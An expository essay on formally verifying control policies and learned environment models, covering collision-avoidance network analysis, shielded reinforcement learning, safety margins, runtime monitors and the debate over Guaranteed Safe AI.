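The verifier reached an answer within 24 hours for only 5 of the 26 ordinary networks. It did so for 12 formula networks trained to copy the teacher's chosen action and for 16 trained to predict the teacher's score for every action. In one case, verification time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43 seconds.

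But most of the answers for the formula networks were "unsafe". The score-predicting formula networks had four safety proofs, the same number as the ordinary networks, so the faster checks did not produce more proofs. The comparison also favoured the formula networks, because the team trained several versions for each task and kept the one with the best verification result, while each task had only one teacher. The two types needed different solvers, and the policies compared on performance were not always the ones compared on verification. The action-copying networks chosen for performance usually matched their teachers, but the score-predicting ones reached the goal up to 70 percentage points less often.

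It is also unclear whether readability made the difference. A person can read one formula easily, but these networks had 128 to 512 of them, each with a weight for every action. The formulas' simple logical structure is probably what helped the verifier. When the team took the input conditions from the task's own rules, the formulas became about five times smaller and fewer checks timed out.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

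The best case for the objection comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers first computed a very large table of advice. A set of 45 neural networks, which Katz and colleagues studied, later compressed an early version of the table by a factor of about 1,000. The system selects one network based on the previous advice and how soon the aircraft will be at the same altitude. Once a second, the selected network recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

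Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. They made assumptions that favour the system, namely that its sensors are perfect, that the aircraft using it follows all advice immediately, and that the other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at a constant speed.

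They did not analyse the inside of the networks. Instead, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to a network, so that every state in a small cell gets the same advice. To find out what that advice is, it is enough to run the network once. The search then goes backwards from the collisions:

1. Take a cell of states in which the aircraft are too close, and pick the advice that came just before.
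2. Use the equations of flight to calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which a network really gives that advice.
4. Repeat until no states remain, in which case this collision cannot happen, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (about ten nautical miles), where the system is not yet active. In that case, a route to a collision exists.

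With fairly coarse rounding, there were 1,267,200 cells to check. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these cases with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 305 to 366 m/s). With finer rounding, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million cases. Just below this range, at 964 feet per second, the aircraft could still collide with the intruder under the original system.

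The proof does not cover the original networks, so an operator relying on it would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft, just as one relying on a proof about a tree has to run the tree. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying at each other at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so the checks could miss the crossing.

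Even so, the search found much more than random testing did. Bak and Tran ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. They found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only about one collision in every 14 batches when the aircraft were approaching the same altitude. Across 150 million simulations of the second kind, no collision involved an own speed above 343 feet per second, although the search had found the one at 964.

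People did not need to read the networks for any of this, but they had to define a collision, decide which speeds and distances to cover, and supply the equations of flight. Between two pieces of advice, the aircraft turns at a constant rate, so each second rotates its velocity by a known angle. The step backwards in time is therefore a multiplication by a matrix, with no approximation error. Other methods for neural policies also need an explicit model of the environment. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses one to compute upper limits on the probability that a policy with random choices reaches an unsafe state.

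Rounding works for any type or size of network, but only when there are few inputs. The search describes each state with five rounded numbers. If each could take 20 values, there would be 3.2 million combinations. With 12 numbers, as in the quadrotor task, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁵.

### Certificates written by AI

Finding a Lyapunov or barrier function used to take an expert or a specialised solver. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a certificate as a formula for each system, along with a formula for the policy if the system needs a controller. Solvers then try to prove each condition. If they fail to settle one, the language model writes a proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the language model, which can try up to five certificates.

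In one example, a system with state (x₁, x₂) must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). It starts within 0.6 of the origin. Its dynamics are

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂,

and the AI proposed the policy

u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²),

with the barrier function B = 1 − x₁² − x₂². B is positive inside the unit circle, which contains every starting state and lies outside the unsafe disc. So it is enough to show that B is increasing everywhere on the circle, because then no run can cross it. The rate of change of B is

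2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂² + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂.

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1. The first two terms add up to at least 1 because neither square is larger than 1, and the third term is never negative. The absolute value of x₁x₂ is at most 0.5, so the last term is at least −0.7. The total is therefore at least 0.3, so the system is safe.

Only one solver could accept the problem, and because of the cosine it timed out after 30 seconds. The AI's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded, using the argument above. Of the 81 certificates that the full system verified, solvers alone could prove all 41 that involved only polynomials, but only 18 of the other 40.

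The 81 successes came from a benchmark of 105 systems. With solvers alone, the method verified 57. Cao and colleagues also compared it with five older tools, including three that use neural or neural-style certificates, on the 51 systems that at least one of these tools supports. The older tools together verified 19, and LLM2Cert verified 40. Only 11 of the 19 results remained valid under the exact conditions, because some tools accept tiny violations or skip the states nearest the target. Bak and Tran mention that network verifiers have a related weakness, since rounding errors in their arithmetic can sometimes make a proof invalid.

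These results favour formulas over networks as certificates, though the older tools verified two systems that LLM2Cert could not. The language model chose its own short policies, so the results do not show that an AI can certify an already trained network. The benchmark also measures only whether those policies meet the conditions. But for tasks where a short formula is good enough, engineers can now get both a readable policy and a machine-checked proof.

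### What readable policies still offer

A policy can be proved safe without being readable, and it is uncertain whether readable policies are easier to verify. None of these experiments compared a decision tree and a neural network with equal reward, using the best current verifier for each.

Readable policies have their clearest advantage when a proof fails. In the simplified Pong game, Bastani and colleagues could repair the faulty tree by hand. Bak and Tran, working with neural networks, could describe each collision in detail but had to guess at the cause. In one case, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π, which represent the same direction. They consider this jump a likely cause. For another collision, they suggested making the system act earlier, which would probably mean retraining the networks.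 Retraining can change the advice in any state, including previously safe ones.

A short policy can also show reviewers that a constraint is missing, which a verifier would not catch because it checks only the constraints people give it. For example, the pole-balancing tree showed that the constraints left out the limits of the cart's track.

Both advantages depend on the policy being short, so they hardly apply to a tree as large as the half-cheetah controller. An engineer choosing between such a tree and a network may as well pick whichever one the verifier can handle.

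## What does a readable model of the environment add to a proof?

A proof about a closed loop needs a dynamics model as well as a policy, because some faults can't be found by studying the policy alone. The braking rule for the wall, for example, is safe only because the brakes slow the car by 5 m/s². On a wet road, where they slow it by only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres instead of 40 to stop from 20 m/s. The rule still waits until the gap is below 50 metres before braking, so the car hits the wall at more than 12 m/s.

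Without a model of the environment, a verifier can check only single decisions. Bastani and colleagues therefore tested their decision tree for Atari Pong only for robustness, and a tree can pass that test but still miss the ball. They expect missing models to be a rare problem in practice, because engineers have the equations of motion for most real robots, including complicated ones such as the walking robot Atlas.

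An engineer can write the model from known physics, learn an equation from data, or train a neural network to predict the next state. Researchers have tried all three, often for safe exploration, which means keeping a system safe while its policy is still learning.

### Known physics

In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) used hand-written models in a training method called REVEL. For each task, they wrote a piecewise linear model that gives a range of possible next states instead of a single prediction. This let them use linear bounds in place of functions that their verifier could not handle. For example, sin θ lies between 2θ/π and θ for angles between 0 and π/2, so a proof that holds for every value between those two lines also holds for sin θ.

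REVEL pairs a neural network with a simple piecewise linear policy and an invariant set that proves the simple policy safe. If every next state that the model allows after the network's action lies in the invariant set, the network acts. Otherwise the simple policy takes over. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train a network to imitate the current simple policy.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the simple policy as its shield.
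3. Fit a new simple policy to the improved system, together with a new safety proof.

Anderson and colleagues chose a design in which no step requires a proof about the network, because the best tools of the time could not verify any of their networks within half an hour. That reason has since weakened. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), for example, runs a verification step in every training iteration for neural policies.

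Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two standard training methods on ten tasks, one of the methods being designed for safety. Both standard methods broke the constraints on eight tasks each, whereas REVEL's proofs rule out violations as long as the hand-written model holds. Updating the shield also helped, as REVEL clearly outperformed a version with a fixed shield on four tasks. But the proofs slowed training. On the eight slower tasks, shield updates took 87 per cent of the training time on average, and on one driving task they took 19,492 seconds, compared with 1,015 for the network. The hand-written model also stays fixed, however much data the system collects.

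### A learned equation

VELM, which Wang and Zhu (2024) introduced in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, needs no hand-written model. It works in rounds:

1. Run a policy in the real environment and record the transitions. In the first round, the policy is random and has no shield.
2. Search for an equation that predicts the next state.
3. Add a margin ε on either side of the prediction, large enough to cover every recorded transition.
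4. Train a neural policy inside this model.
5. Build a simpler policy that imitates the network, and prove it safe in the model for the whole length of the task.
6. Use that proof as a shield while the network collects more data, and go back to step 2 if a transition falls outside the predicted range.

Step 2 uses symbolic regression, which builds formulas from the variables, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sine and cosine. Unlike sparse regression, it does not need a fixed list of candidate terms. For cart-pole, with angle θ, angular velocity ω, cart velocity v and push u, it found these equations for the pole:

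θ′ = θ + 0.02ω

ω′ = ω − (0.029u + (0.001v + 0.002ω² + 0.001ω − 0.02) sin θ) cos θ + 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58)

The first equation defines angular velocity, with a time step of 0.02 seconds. The last term of the second equation is mostly gravity. Since 1.58 is close to π/2, cos(θ − 1.58) is close to sin θ, so a leaning pole speeds up in the direction it leans. An upright, still pole should stay still if nothing pushes the cart, but the equation gives it an angular velocity of about −0.003 after one step. A reader can see that this error arises because 1.58 is not exactly π/2, and the margin ε can absorb it.

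The simpler policy in step 5 has a separate linear rule for each time step. The reachability tool Flow* computes the set of states the system can reach at each step under these rules, allowing for every error up to ε. If a set crosses a safety limit, VELM makes small random changes to the rules' coefficients, measures how each change affects the overshoot, and adjusts the rules to reduce it. It repeats this until every set is safe and the rules imitate the network as closely as they can.

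The union of these sets is the verified region. When the network proposes an action, the shield computes the range of possible next states. If any single set, for a step up to and including the next, contains the whole range, the network acts. If not, the shield uses the linear rule for the latest set that contains the current state, and the proof guarantees that this rule leads into the following set. Either way, the system stays in the verified region as long as the real next state is always in the predicted range.

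That condition matters more as runs get longer. If the chance of leaving the predicted range is at most 0.1 per cent per step, the guarantee holds for 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.999 to the power 200, or about 82 per cent. The model also describes the environment only at the moments when the controller makes a decision, so the proof does not cover what happens between decisions.

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten tasks, including a pendulum, cruise control, obstacle avoidance, three versions of cart-pole and a seven-variable molecular network. After the unprotected first round, VELM had almost no safety violations. It took 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier shielding method, and was safer on every task than a method that limits violations only on average.

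The shield usually reduced reward only a little. On nine tasks, VELM got about as much reward as SAC, a standard reinforcement learning method with no safety mechanism. One of these tasks rewards moving a cart far from the centre but forbids moving it more than 0.9 units away, so a good policy has to operate close to the limit. The exception was the molecular network task, which starts near the unsafe region. On that task, the shield overrode the neural policy 49 per cent of the time, and the reward was lower. Learning the equations took about 9 per cent of the running time, and building the shields took about 28 per cent.

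### Looking only a few steps ahead

Three members of the REVEL team developed SPICE, which replaces the hand-written model with one learned from data (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022, *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*). SPICE works backwards through the learned model from a constraint to find its weakest precondition, which is the loosest condition on the present that guarantees the constraint will hold in the future.

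In one of their examples, a car has velocity 0.9 and must not exceed 1. An acceleration a changes the velocity by 0.1a, plus an unknown error of at most 0.01. For the next two steps, assuming the worst errors, the constraint becomes

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

So a₀ can be at most 0.9, and a₀ + a₁ at most 0.8. If the policy proposes a₀ = 1, the shield replaces it with the nearest allowed value, which is 0.9 if the car can brake at the next step and 0.8 if it can only coast.

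Before each decision, SPICE replaces the learned model with a linear approximation around the current state. The approximation gets worse further from that state, so SPICE can look only a few steps ahead. Wang and Zhu report that the recommended number is five.

A short horizon can lead to a crash even with a perfect model. In the wall example, suppose the car is 45 metres away at 20 m/s and the shield checks five half-second steps ahead. If the car holds its speed for one step and then brakes for four, it covers 10 + 30 = 40 metres and has not yet hit the wall, so the shield allows it to hold its speed. Half a second later, the car needs 40 metres to stop and has only 35. The braking rule would have made the car brake at 45 metres, because its proof has no time limit.

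In Anderson and colleagues' own tests, SPICE had 89 per cent fewer safety violations on average than a standard safe training method, and 73 per cent fewer than a method in which a neural network predicts danger. But many violations remained, including 1,861 on an obstacle course and 1,211 on a pendulum. On cruise control, SPICE had 286 violations, compared with 137 for the method that uses a network to predict danger. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation and the short horizon were responsible.

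These weaknesses also make VELM's 99.7 per cent advantage hard to interpret. Wang and Zhu describe SPICE's model as a neural network, but the implementation in the SPICE paper fits a piecewise linear function, which is also symbolic, so the comparison is little evidence that equations are better than networks. VELM's advantage more likely comes from its proof covering the whole task. SPICE's shield also intervened in 81 per cent of steps on cart-pole, against 12 per cent for VELM's, which suggests that SPICE's approximation ruled out many safe actions.

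### A neural network as the model

Wang and Zhu chose equations partly because errors build up when a verifier analyzes a neural model over many steps. If overestimation widens the reachable set by 10 per cent at each step, the set is about 117 times as wide as it needs to be after 50 steps.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, showed that training can limit this problem. Both their policy and their dynamics model are neural networks. They train the policy until a verifier, α,β-CROWN, can prove it safe for one step, then for two, and so on. They keep regions of starting states that fail or nearly fail in the training data so that later training does not undo earlier progress. If one policy cannot cover all the starting states, they train others for the rest and choose between them at the start of each run.

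The table shows the number of steps proved safe from every starting state. The last column gives the best result for five other training methods, checked in the same way.

| Task | State variables | Dynamics network | Steps proved | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 2 layers of 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles by car | 4 | 2 layers of 10 | 50 | 13 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 2 layers of 6 | 50 | 14 |
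| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 2 layers of 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 2 layers of 16 | 15 | 4 |

The last quadrotor has more variables than the ten-variable system described earlier, but 15 steps last only 0.3 seconds. The policies also had no violations over 500 steps in tests from ten million sampled starting states, which is encouraging but not a proof. On lane following, the reward was 214, compared with 383 for the best other method. On the other tasks, the reward was closer to those of the alternatives.

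The dynamics networks are very small, and Wu and colleagues treat them as exact. Their proofs include no margin like VELM's ε, so they apply to the real system only if the network predicts it perfectly.

More recent tools can handle larger networks. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, computed reachable sets for a dynamics network with three layers of 96 units over ten steps. Their tool was about 100 times faster than an existing method, with slightly looser sets. Training dynamics networks to keep these sets small made their predictions only slightly less accurate. The sets stayed fairly tight over runs five times as long, although the actions in these runs were planned in advance, not chosen by a policy that reacts to the state. For neural controllers in continuous time, the sets grew much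 faster, and in 42 per cent of runs they became infinitely large. Splitting the starting sets reduced this to 24 per cent.

Shen and Chou also computed reachable sets for six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables in about 0.2 seconds. This tested the tool's speed and precision but did not prove that the quadrotors avoid each other.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) add error margins to a learned network. They set the margins from the network's errors on separate test runs, so that a chosen share of new runs should stay inside them. On cart-pole, their policies kept a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, compared with about 20 for other methods. They also tested on half-cheetah and a car with 72 state variables.

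This guarantee is a fairly modest probability. The margins in the experiments were meant to hold for 90 per cent of runs, and the calculation lowers the guarantee further because only 2,000 starting states were checked. Even if all of them pass, the guaranteed probability of safety is at most about 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 83 per cent. Margins meant to hold for more runs would raise this number, but they would have to be wider, which makes the safety check harder to pass.

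### What the readable form contributes

Equations plausibly give tighter bounds, but none of these experiments isolates that effect. VELM uses an equation for the environment and also replaces the neural policy with linear rules in the proof, and either change could explain its long horizons. Shen and Chou's results show that a neural model can stay tractable if engineers train it for that purpose. A fair test would fit an equation and a network to the same data, then compare how many steps the verifier can prove safe with each, using the same policy and verifier.

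The evidence that readability reduces the need for data is no clearer. Anderson and colleagues argue that SPICE needs less dangerous experience than a network that predicts danger, because SPICE can use safe transitions to learn how the system moves, while the other network needs examples of unsafe runs. But this advantage comes from learning a dynamics model, whether or not anyone can read it.

Equations may also predict better in unfamiliar states, and Wang and Zhu cite studies in which symbolic regression did so. But VELM's margin comes only from recorded transitions, so an equation that stays accurate in unfamiliar states makes the system safer in practice without strengthening the proof for those states.

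A shield can also work with models that are neither short equations nor neural networks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty in its predictions, and a backup policy prepared in advance. The backup policy can be as simple as a linear rule, which makes it much easier to verify than the learned policy. *RECREG* (2026) uses data to estimate the probabilities of different next states and checks a limited number of steps ahead. It also has a mode that estimates the danger of each action directly, without learning a dynamics model.

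Readability helps most when people know the form of the equations but not all the constants. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) addresses this case. A person uses an interactive theorem prover to prove a symbolic controller safe, leaving uncertain quantities as parameters, and the shield adapts as data about them arrive. In the wall example, the braking strength is unknown, so let b be a lower bound on it. The proof holds for any such b if the car brakes whenever the gap is below v²/(2b) + 0.5v. If early measurements show only that the braking strength is at least 4 m/s², the threshold at 20 m/s is 60 metres. If later measurements raise b to 4.8 m/s², the threshold falls to about 52 metres, and nobody has to redo the proof. By contrast, engineers would have to rerun the verifier after retraining a neural model, and VELM has to recompute its reachable sets after refitting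 an equation.

Reading the model could also help, but these experiments did not test that. In VELM, software finds the equation and passes it straight to the verifier, so the safety results do not depend on anyone reading it. An engineer who read the cart-pole equation could notice that it wrongly predicts drift for an upright pole, and could remove the drift by replacing 1.58 with π/2. The verifier would then have to check the corrected model, with a new margin fitted to the data.

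## What is a safety proof worth if the model is wrong?

The wet road showed that the proof for the wall example fails if the brakes are much weaker than the model assumes. A smaller error can also cause a crash. Suppose that the brakes slow the car by 4 m/s², not by the 5 m/s² in the model. The car is 51 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. The policy's threshold at that speed is 50 metres, so it holds the speed for half a second and the gap falls to 41 metres. From then on it brakes at every decision. According to the model, the car can stop within 40 metres, but the real car needs 20²/8 = 50. At the wall, its speed v satisfies

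v² = 20² − 2 × 4 × 41 = 72,

so it crashes at about 8.5 m/s.

The proof is still valid, but it shows that the car never hits the wall only if the brakes decelerate the car at 5 m/s², and these brakes are weaker than that. Running the verifier again would not reveal the problem, because it checks the model, not the car.

### What a margin costs

Suppose that engineers know only that the braking strength b lies between 4 and 5 m/s². Planning for the weakest brakes, as the adaptive shield did, gives this rule:

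- if d ≥ v²/8 + 0.5v, hold the current speed;
- otherwise, brake.

To prove the rule safe for the whole range, we have to preserve the condition d ≥ v²/8. The case in which the policy holds the speed works as before. If the car brakes for t seconds, it covers a distance x = vt − bt²/2, so the gap shrinks by x. The stopping distance from the new speed is

(v − bt)²/8 = v²/8 − (b/4)x.

The stopping distance has shrunk by (b/4)x, which is at least x because b is at least 4. The gap is therefore still at least as long as the stopping distance, so the car can't hit the wall.

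The proof never uses the upper limit of 5, because when the obstacle is a wall, stronger brakes can only help. If the obstacle is another car, engineers also need an upper limit on how hard that car can brake.

The new rule is more cautious, with a threshold of 127.5 metres at 30 m/s instead of 105. If the brakes really deliver 5 m/s², a car that starts 60 metres away at 20 m/s now takes 6 seconds to stop instead of 5. To cover a wet road, where the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², the threshold at 20 m/s would have to rise from 60 to 90 metres, far more than the car needs on most days.

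Using a range for b allows for errors in its value but not for effects that the model leaves out. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 4 m/s². Starting from 60 metres at 20 m/s, the policy holds the speed once and then brakes at 50 metres. The car covers 6 metres before the brakes respond, leaving 44 metres when it needs 50 to stop. It hits the wall at about 6.9 m/s, even though a deceleration of 4 m/s² is within the range that the proof covers.

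### Where the margin comes from

Engineers have several ways to set a margin, and each rests on a different assumption.

The most direct is to add a bounded disturbance to the model:

s′ = f(s, π(s)) + w,

where w can take any value up to a fixed limit. For the car, f predicts that half a second of braking removes 2.5 m/s, and w gives back anything from 0 to 0.5. The verifier has to prove safety for every possible w at every step. This involves no probabilities, but the real error must never exceed the limit. The limit may come from physics or from a manufacturer's tolerances. VELM takes it from the largest error in the recorded data, so a single worse transition is enough to break the assumption.

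Another option is to use the spread of an ensemble's predictions as the margin, but the models can all share the same mistake. If every recorded stop was on a dry road, they will all estimate b at close to 5, and their small spread won't indicate what happens in the rain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. In theory, Bayesian inference solves this by assigning a probability to every model that could explain the data, but the exact calculation is usually intractable, so engineers have to approximate it.

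Ma and colleagues set their margins with conformal prediction, which uses the model's errors on separate test runs. Suppose engineers make 99 test stops, record the model's largest error in each, and sort these errors by size. If the next stop comes from the same mix of conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore at least 95 per cent likely to be no larger than the 95th smallest test error, which becomes the margin. The method makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors or the form of the model.

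The margin assumes that the next stop resembles the tests, which is false if the car was tested in summer and drives in winter. High confidence also takes a lot of data. A margin that fails at most once in a million runs requires at least 999,999 test runs.

Retraining the policy can break the same assumption, because a new policy may take the system to states that the old one rarely visited. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, discusses this problem for models that simplify the environment by grouping similar states. The abstraction error measures how much such a model's transitions and rewards differ from the real ones. Existing estimates of this error tend to be conservative, and many assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the agent has explored every state.

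Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that trains mainly in one corridor of a warehouse and then finds a shortcut. The model predicts the shortcut is safe because the data contain none of the forklifts that use it. Suppose the shortcut appears in one of every 1,000 recorded trips and the model is wrong about it every time. The model's error rate is then 0.1 per cent on the recorded trips, but 100 per cent under a new policy that takes the shortcut on every trip.

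To prevent this, Delgrange wants agents to update their error estimates as they collect data, and verifiers to mark poorly explored routes as uncertified. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is provably better under all of them. This method has worked in small problems with finitely many states, but it needs a lot of data.

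VELM's guarantee weakened with every step. In the general formula given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the guarantee over n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A car that makes a decision every half second makes 7,200 in an hour. With an ε of 0.1 per cent, the guarantee for that hour is below 0.1 per cent. A 99 per cent guarantee would require an ε of about 1.4 in a million. The formula also gives no useful guarantee for the car with weak brakes, because the model is wrong every time the car brakes.

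### Checking the model while the system runs

Engineers can also compare the model with reality during operation. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed for KeYmaera X, uses the model in the safety proof to derive a formula that relates each measurement to the next. If two consecutive measurements satisfy the formula, the model allows that transition and the proof still applies. Otherwise, the system switches to a backup action.

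For braking strengths between 4 and 5 m/s², the check on the speed after half a second of braking is

v − 2.5 ≤ v′ ≤ v − 2,

provided that the car is still moving. On the wet road, the speed falls by only 1.25 m/s and the check fails.

A monitor can raise the alarm too late to prevent a crash. In the crash at the start of this section, the original model predicts a speed of 17.5 m/s after the first half second of braking, and the real speed is 18 m/s. A monitor would detect this mismatch at once, but by then the car is 31.5 metres from the wall and needs 40.5 metres to stop. It is already braking as hard as it can, so no backup action can help.

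A monitor prevents a crash only if it detects the error while a safe action is still available. For example, the car could test its brakes for half a second when it is 100 metres from the wall. Its speed would fall to 18 m/s, and with 90.5 metres left it could switch to the more cautious threshold. The monitor also needs accurate sensors. If each speed reading can be off by 0.3 m/s, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.6 m/s, and a single test can't reliably distinguish braking of 4 m/s² from 5 m/s². Even a perfect test on dry asphalt can't detect a patch of ice further along the road.

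The backup needs its own safety argument. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. They propose a simpler backup that guarantees less and makes weaker assumptions about the environment. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. That reduces n in the formula above, though the risk builds up again in each new period.

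### Can reading the model reveal the error?

Suppose an engineer reads the fitted equation v′ = v − 2.5u, where u is 1 when the car brakes. The equation has no term for the slope of the road. On a 10 per cent downhill gradient, gravity accelerates the car at nearly 1 m/s², so brakes that slow it at 5 m/s² on the flat slow it at only about 4 m/s². This is almost exactly the error that caused the crash, and the engineer could find it without a driving test.

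A list of a neural network's inputs would also show that the network has no information about the slope, so a readable equation is not strictly necessary for this. An equation helps more when the model includes a variable but uses it wrongly. Here the coefficient of v is exactly 1, so the equation predicts that a coasting car never slows down. An engineer would recognise that air resistance and friction are missing. No single weight in a neural network would show that mistake, although a test with the brakes off would expose it.

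A short equation can also look right and be wrong. The equation above is what remains if the fitting procedure deletes the small term 0.02uv from the earlier example of brakes that weaken at high speed. It matches textbook physics exactly, so a reviewer would probably approve it. But the real car needs about 45 metres to stop from 20 m/s, not the 40 the equation predicts. Another reason for caution is that people in the apartment-price experiments who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its mistakes.

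An engineer can read an interpretable model to see what it assumes, then take measurements to check whether those assumptions are true. Each term missing from the model suggests a test, such as braking downhill, in the rain or with hot brakes. An engineer with a neural model can run the same tests but gets less help from the model in choosing them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make the world model central to Guaranteed Safe AI, a much broader proposal. They argue that AI systems in critical roles should carry quantitative guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear plants do. Such a guarantee has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world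 model has to include every effect relevant to the specification, and where possible it should overestimate the range of outcomes.

Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to inspect the world model, even if the AI itself remains unreadable, because the safety guarantee is only as good as its assumptions. They rank world models by how much safety each type would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally derived from the laws of physics rank higher still.

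Dalrymple and colleagues think it may be much easier to build a readable world model than a readable policy that performs well. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a policy that plays chess well. The same may be true of robots, because engineers usually know their equations of motion, while VIPER's decision-tree policy for the simulated half-cheetah robot was too large to read. Dalrymple and colleagues say this may differ between domains and needs to be tested by experiment.

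Readable policies remain an alternative when the world is too hard to model. Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the proposal, describes a small example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A neural network had learned to add numbers, and an automated tool analysed it and wrote Python code that did the same job. Tegmark's team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition has no environment, so a wrong world model could not invalidate this proof. But a proof that a car avoids a wall always depends on a correct model of the brakes, however readable the policy is.

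### Objections about physics and people

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. For example, before the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in its landing software, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk to software. Dickson also notes that self-driving cars do not come with proofs that they will never crash, despite the money and lives at stake. He expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of the physical world for short periods.

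Dickson considers living things even harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what was possible. Predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating trillions of more complicated cells. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state in enough detail. He adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

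In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that adding a world model shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spend that effort studying what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated several of these objections and gave three answers. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. The braking proof does this when it covers a range of braking strengths. But a model can include only the kinds of uncertainty that someone thought of, and nobody had thought of the delayed brakes.

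Their second answer is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a harmful plan only has to work in one way, while a safety proof has to cover every way that harm could happen. The AI's knowledge may also be spread across a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

The third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to critics who prefer testing, because anyone who trusts a clean test record also assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests, and the record does not list those conditions. When the car with weak brakes crashes, investigators can find the number 5 in the model and replace it. This doesn't settle whether the model is worth the work of building it. Where the assumptions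 are very uncertain, Hatfield-Dodds could fairly reply that a list of threats makes them just as explicit with much less work.

Human behaviour is especially hard to model, because an accurate model would be about as complicated as a human. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours instead of a prediction, and requiring safety for all of them. This keeps the model readable but can make the system too cautious. For example, if a car must always be able to stop in case a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the original braking rule limits it to 5 m/s (18 km/h) when a pedestrian is 5 metres ahead, so it would crawl along a busy street. A narrower set of behaviours would let it drive faster, but the proof would rely on pedestrians staying within that set.

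Some supporters replied that Dickson had criticised the most ambitious version of the idea. One commenter on his essay noted that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much narrower guarantees, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain known pathogens. A machine could check a sequence against a list without simulating a human body. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, accepted most of Dickson's specific points in his own reply. But he expected AI to become much better at mathematics, which would make formal methods easier to use, and to make attackers more dangerous, which would make those methods more necessary.

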